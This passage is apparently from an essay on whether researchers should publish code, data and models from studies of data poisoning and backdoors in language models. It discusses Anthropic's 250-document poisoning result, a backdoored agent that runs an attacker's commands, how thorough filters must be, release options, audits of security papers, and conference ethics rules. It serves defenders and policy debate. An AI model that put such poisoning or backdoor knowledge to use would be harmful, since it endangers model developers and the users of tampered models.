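| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | Public | No mention in the main text | No mention in the main text |

The danger of the installed behaviour does not explain these choices. Souly and colleagues withheld code that makes models write gibberish, while Hu and colleagues published code for an attack that runs commands on a user's computer. Differences between research groups don't fully explain the choices either, because Javier Rando is an author of both papers and of the 2024 paper that promised to release almost everything.

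### The case for publishing the 250-document study

Anthropic acknowledges that publishing the 250-document result could encourage people to try such attacks. It argues that the benefits outweigh this risk, partly because poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned text first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model. Defenders will make these checks only if they know the attack is practical.

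Timing favours defenders in one respect, because data that a developer collected before the study came out cannot contain poison inspired by it. Developers can also improve their filters before they collect more. But attackers move first only within a single training run. Before the next one, they can read about published defences and change their approach. Somebody who downloads a tampered model is worse off than the developer, because they usually can't inspect the data it was trained on.

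Inspection also has to catch enough poisoned documents to stop the attack. In the 250-document study, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, and 250 were enough. To bring the number down to 100, a filter has to remove 90 per cent of the poisoned documents if an attacker gets 1,000 into a dataset, and 99 per cent if the attacker gets 10,000 in. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all of the poison.

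Results from Hu and colleagues suggest that a good but imperfect filter for poisoned data would still help. In one series of runs, the backdoored agent ran the attacker's command on 20 per cent of prompts when 0.1 per cent of the data was poisoned. With 99.5 per cent less poison, it did so on 1.4 per cent. They trained only one model at each level, so the 1.4 per cent figure is uncertain, but the drop is large.

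A developer can remove likely poison more easily than it can find out whether it has been attacked, because false alarms matter less when it simply deletes suspicious text. The largest model in the 250-document study trained on roughly 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000 would flag about 155,000 of them. Deleting these would hardly affect the model, but checking each by hand for one minute would take about 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

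Anthropic also argues that the result is less useful to attackers than to defenders. In its view, the attackers' main problem has always been getting any text into the dataset, not the number of documents, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make it longer.

This argument is weaker, and it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in the same account that needing only 250 documents makes the attack far more accessible. The number matters a lot to an outsider who has to place each document separately. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated, placing 250 documents would take about 190,000 attempts. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the largest model's data, as earlier researchers had assumed, would take about 120 million attempts.

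Publication can persuade people that an attack is worth trying, as it may have done with the organisers of Poison Fountain, but it doesn't change how many documents an attack needs.

Anthropic adds that attackers have to design backdoors that survive post-training. Other studies suggest that this obstacle is not always large. Zhang and colleagues had already found that three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after post-training. Hu and colleagues later found that a backdoor could survive the longer training that turns a model into an agent.

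The best reason for publishing the result is that it corrected the mistaken belief that a large dataset protects against poisoning. A developer that believed this would have had little reason to look for a few hundred bad documents. The finding and the description are enough to correct the mistake, so this argument doesn't require releasing the code as well.

Withholding the code probably delays attackers very little. Anthropic's public account explains how the team made the poisoned documents, so a competent programmer could quickly rewrite that code. Outside researchers would find it much harder to replace the 72 trained models, because retraining them all would cost about $525,000 at the same chip speed and price. Releasing them would help people who build detectors, and it would create little danger because the models are small and produce gibberish in response to a published trigger.

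### Options between full release and refusal

Researchers can choose several intermediate options, and can use different ones for different components.

| Option | What it preserves | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Approved outsiders can repeat the work and test defences | A recipient leaks the material, or the gatekeeper turns away people who need it |
| Delayed release | Everyone can check the work eventually | The weakness is still there on the release date |
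| Harmless stand-in behaviour | Researchers can study publicly how a backdoor forms and persists | A harmful behaviour may act differently, or someone may substitute one |
| Release to affected developers only | People who control training can test their own defences | Some developers are left out, and outsiders can't check the response |

Gated access suits trained weights better than simple code. Weights can be expensive to recreate, and relatively few people need them for research, so an application process hinders attackers without excluding many defenders. If someone can rewrite the code in an afternoon, the process mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) released poisoned datasets publicly, arguing that the attack was too simple for gating to provide meaningful protection.

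Under a stricter form of gating, the researchers who made the weights would keep them. Other teams would submit detectors, and the researchers would run them and return the scores. This would allow fair comparisons without giving anyone a backdoored model. But the other teams couldn't explore the model freely to understand why a detector failed, and the researchers would have to pay for the computing and keep the service running.

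Delayed release works best when the authors expect a particular change by the release date. A dataset maintainer might need two months to add hashes, or a developer might need six to replace a poisoned model. No such date exists for a weakness shared by every model trained on public text, and a fixed delay may only postpone the risk. None of the authors in the table who withheld material set a date for releasing it.

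Poisoned data and trained weights are safer to share if the attack teaches the model a harmless behaviour, such as producing gibberish, because nobody gains much from a model that does this. Using a harmless behaviour makes code less safe to share than data or weights, since someone may be able to replace that behaviour with a harmful one and keep the rest of the code.

Testing only harmless backdoors can also give misleading results. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived post-training even when only 0.001 per cent of the training data was poisoned. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not measurably weaken their safety after post-training, even at 0.1 per cent. Testing only the gibberish backdoor would have led researchers to overestimate the danger of the other one. They could also make the reverse error,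 because a harmful behaviour may persist where a harmless one fades. Researchers therefore need some tests of harmful behaviour, which they could run privately and report without releasing the materials.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large developer could deliberately include harmless backdoors in a major training run, at several levels of poisoning, and measure which ones survived. Only large developers could run this experiment, which would provide evidence about much larger models than outside researchers can afford to train and give detection researchers a known target. The developer would have to accept a deliberate, though harmless, flaw in an expensive model, and outsiders would learn from the experiment only if the developer published the results.

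Sharing the working attack only with affected developers gives it to people who can change how models are trained. Lee and colleagues thought coordinated disclosure did not apply because they had found no flaw in a specific product. But companies that train models on public code could still use the poisoned data to test their filters.

Sharing an attack privately with selected companies favours the largest ones, because researchers are likely to think of them first. Smaller developers, dataset maintainers and independent detection researchers may get nothing. A company that receives the attack might decide that a repair is too expensive, and nobody outside could show customers that its models remain vulnerable. Researchers could reduce that risk by giving the same material to an independent body with the staff to test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and agreeing beforehand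 that it may publish whether each company's defence works.

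## How often authors withhold, and what conferences require

Most of the recent studies of training attacks described so far withheld some code, data or models, but these studies are not a random sample. Two audits of larger groups of papers on related attacks show what authors release and how rarely they explain what they leave out.

### Papers on language-model security

In *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) read 80 peer-reviewed papers on attacking and defending language models. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, for "security" together with terms such as "backdoor" and "adversarial". Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. For each paper, they recorded whether its authors discussed ethics, mentioned misuse, reported warning a vendor and published code. They followed the links to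 code and did not count empty repositories or broken links as usable code.

Of the 80 papers, 41 (51 per cent) did not discuss ethics, none reported coordinated disclosure, and 29 (36 per cent) had no usable public code. Many authors had tested older public models such as BERT, or small models they had trained themselves, so they may have thought there was no vendor to warn. Lent and colleagues argue that people still use BERT and that researchers could still notify Google, which released it. Some authors may have warned a vendor without reporting it.

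The audit's appendix lists 33 papers on backdoors, the group closest to training attacks. Nine of them (27 per cent) contain no discussion of ethics, compared with 32 of the other 47 papers (68 per cent). The share without usable code was 36 per cent in both groups.

| Backdoor papers | Number | Mention misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Present an attack, usable code | 12 | 11 |
| Present an attack, no usable code | 5 | 1 |
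| Defence only, usable code | 9 | 3 |
| Defence only, no usable code | 7 | 4 |

Missing code is poor evidence that authors chose to withhold it. If they had left it out because it was dangerous, most of the missing code should belong to attack papers that discuss misuse. Only one of the five attack papers without code discussed misuse, and the other four did not discuss ethics at all. Defence papers lacked code more often than attack papers did. Four of the seven defence papers without usable code linked to an empty repository or a dead page, so their authors had apparently meant to publish it.

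Lent and colleagues consider it a failing when a paper doesn't release its code, because attackers will find time to rebuild an attack and busy defenders may not. They advise authors to release code when appropriate and to explain why if they don't. They add that authors who think their code is too dangerous to publish should ask whether the paper itself should be public.

Security research, which they hold up as the better example, has a mixed record. Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, found ethics-related terms in only 22.3 per cent of the papers that the four leading security conferences accepted in 2024. Many of those papers probably raised few ethical questions, so this is only a loose comparison.

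### Papers on hacking agents

The second audit, *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each built an AI agent to break into computer systems. Happe and Cito found 35 of them through Scopus, a database of academic papers, and the other 19 among preprints that cite two early studies in the field. They scored each paper on 11 points, drawn mostly from conference rules and the Menlo Report, a 2012 guide to ethics in computing research from the US Department of Homeland Security. Happe scored the papers first, two AI models repeated the scoring, and both researchers settled the disagreements. Five of the 54 papers were their own.

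In 57 per cent of the papers, the authors recognised dual use, meaning that attackers could use the agent too. Only 15 per cent reported a concrete mitigation, such as telling a vendor about a flaw, restricting access to the code, or giving defenders specific advice about AI attackers, but 91 per cent described how the authors had protected their own test environment. Nine papers reported bypassing an AI model's safeguards, and none reported telling the model's provider.

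| What the authors did with the agent | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Released the code | 21 | 39% |
| Printed the attack prompts but did not release the full code | 6 | 11% |
| Withheld the code or gated access for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Said nothing about availability | 23 | 43% |

Happe and Cito compared the 27 papers that released code or prompts with the 27 that did not. Authors who released something were more likely to recognise dual use (70 per cent against 44 per cent) and to offer countermeasures, even if only generic advice (41 per cent against 26 per cent). This is weak evidence that authors who withhold are less careful, because 23 of the 27 papers that released nothing did not mention availability. Only four gave security as the reason, too few for a useful comparison.

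Those four papers are half of the eight that reported any concrete mitigation. Apart from any general advice, withholding was the only mitigation they reported. The share of authors who deliberately withheld for security could be anywhere from 7 to 50 per cent, depending on how many of the authors who gave no reason for withholding had security in mind.

In both audits, authors who published attack code were more likely to discuss misuse. Careful research groups may do both, or the decision to publish may prompt authors to defend it. Neither audit can distinguish between these explanations.

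Research on hacking agents resembles research on training attacks in that both produce working code, a skilled reader may be able to rebuild it, and often no single vendor can remove the danger. But someone can download a hacking agent, use it against a new target the same day, and improve it by plugging in a better model. Code for poisoning data is harder to use, because the attacker still has to get the data into a developer's training set. Researchers who build hacking agents therefore have more reason to withhold their code, yet few said they withheld it. The 7 per cent figure is for hacking agents and is not an estimate for training attacks.

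### What the 2026 conference rules require

Most of the papers in both audits predate the current conference rules. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six security conferences. "Conditional" in this table means a rule applies only in some cases or the conference encourages the practice without requiring it.

| Conference | Ethics section | Analysis of benefits and harms | Mitigation | Coordinated disclosure |
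|---|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required | Conditional |
| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| IEEE EuroS&P | Not specified | Required | Not specified | Not specified |
| ACM AsiaCCS | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

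All six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX Security has the most detailed rules, and CCS tells its authors to follow USENIX Security's ethics policy.

In its 2026 call for papers, USENIX lists data poisoning and backdoors among the attacks it wants studied, so its rules apply directly to training attacks. Authors must identify everyone the research or its publication could affect. They must describe the harms they have reduced and those they have not, and justify both doing the work and publishing it. USENIX acknowledges that the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish.

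USENIX also expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they find it. It may reject a paper if its authors haven't done this before submitting, unless they make a convincing case for waiting. It suggests reporting widespread flaws through a coordinating body such as CISA, which would help researchers warn many model developers at once.

Machine-learning conferences also receive papers on training attacks. NeurIPS, one of the largest, gives authors a checklist. Several of the security researchers whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed wanted their own conferences to adopt something similar. They thought a checklist would make ethics sections more structured and reduce rejections on formal grounds.

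Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will lead to much more mitigation, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the possible harm. They want conferences to ask directly how authors will release an attack and what defenders should do about it. USENIX Security made ethics sections mandatory in 2025 and rejected over 20 per cent of submissions in the first round, mainly because the section was missing. The interviews give some support to Happe and Cito's doubts, as two junior researchers said they had copied text from other papers or had a language model write the section.

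USENIX no longer requires an ethics appendix, according to its preliminary call for the 2027 conference, but it strongly encourages one, and reviewers will still judge the ethics of every paper. Authors must still explain what they are and aren't sharing.

### The duty to share code and its exception

The conferences that ask authors to limit harm also want them to publish their code. IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors of accepted papers to share it. In 2026, USENIX Security required authors to submit code, data and other materials with their papers, or explain why they couldn't.

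Such rules can change behaviour a great deal. *USENIX Security*, an online tally of research materials from the conference, lists 142 sets as available in 2024 and 394 in 2025, when the open-science policy began. The tally doesn't show how many authors asked for an exception or how often reviewers refused one.

The 2026 call accepts three main reasons for not sharing: licensing restrictions, harm to the people studied, and the need "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed". Reviewers decide whether a reason is good enough. If they reject it, USENIX's call for artifacts says, the authors must share the material or lose the paper. The exception covers only the sensitive parts. Researchers presenting a training attack could withhold the program that writes the poisoned documents, but would still have to publish their ordinary training and testing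 code. For sensitive material, USENIX recommends a permanent archive that restricts access.

The exception suits a software exploit, because the vendor will usually issue a patch and the authors can then publish the code. It is harder to apply to a weakness that nobody knows how to fix. The authors could argue that they may withhold the code for as long as no defence is in use. A reviewer could reply that no defence is on its way, so the authors are asking for a permanent exemption from a rule that seems to allow only a delay.

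The 2027 call avoids this problem by listing "adversarial risk" as a reason for withholding material, without mentioning defences. It also asks authors to give reviewers the material in confidence where possible, even if they will never publish it. Reviewers can then check that the attack works without making it public. This removes most of the conflict between the two duties, though other researchers still can't repeat the experiment.

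### Who should decide

Authors make the first decision about whether to withhold an attack, often alone. They know how hard it was to build, and they can test how easily someone else could rebuild it from the paper, but they usually know much less about model developers' defences. They may also benefit from either choice. Releasing code can help an author's career, because researchers tend to cite work they can run and build on, while withholding it can hide mistakes or preserve a lead over rival groups. USENIX warns authors not to choose the answer they want and then look for an ethical argument to support it.

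Reviewers have less at stake and can compare the paper with others in the field, but they see it only after the authors have finished the research. USENIX also lets authors post a preprint or give talks during the review. If authors post the code with the preprint, the reviewers' opinion comes too late to keep it private.

Several conferences have research ethics committees. Hantke and colleagues studied them through conference documents and interviews with 20 researchers. A committee usually sees only papers that reviewers have flagged, and reviewers who focus on technical questions may miss ethical ones. The committee can question the authors and make a recommendation, but the conference's chairs decide. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee before starting a study. Senior members thought the committees lacked the time for this, and two recalled an earlier advice service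 that had closed because few people used it.

A reviewer may also work for a company that the attack affects. Lent and colleagues describe a hypothetical reviewer who learns from a confidential manuscript that their employer's software has a severe flaw. Telling the employer could protect its users but would break the authors' trust. The reviewer would not face this choice if the authors had warned the company before submitting the paper.

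University ethics boards can intervene earliest, because they can stop a study before it begins. But they mainly protect human participants and often lack technical expertise, and many countries don't have them. Both USENIX and CCS tell authors that a board's approval does not settle whether the work is ethical. A researcher who poisons a model in a private laboratory has no human participants and would probably not need approval. In Happe and Cito's audit, ethics review seemed relevant to only ten of the 54 papers. Universities also want to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, which may make them too cautious about code that would help defenders.

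Affected developers know which of their models are vulnerable and when a repair might be ready, so researchers should ask them. But developers also have the strongest reason to keep a weakness quiet, and Lent and colleagues note that some organisations are still notorious for trying to hide theirs. A developer that could veto publication might exaggerate the danger or keep postponing the repair. Researchers can't always rely on a developer's promises either. Hantke and colleagues interviewed people who mentioned vendors that had broken embargoes.

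Sometimes the developer is also the author, as Anthropic was with the 250-document study. That finding applied to the whole industry, so publishing it did not single out Anthropic. It would be harder for a developer to decide fairly whether to publish a serious weakness found only in its own models.

Authors should probably propose what to release and explain why, with reviewers deciding after they examine the attack in confidence. Developers should supply evidence about repairs but have no veto. This works only if authors keep the disputed code offline until the review ends, which conferences could make a condition of submission.

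Conferences have no say over papers that authors post online and never submit. An outside body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could examine the attacks in those papers, though someone else would need to make the decisions about the institute's own research.
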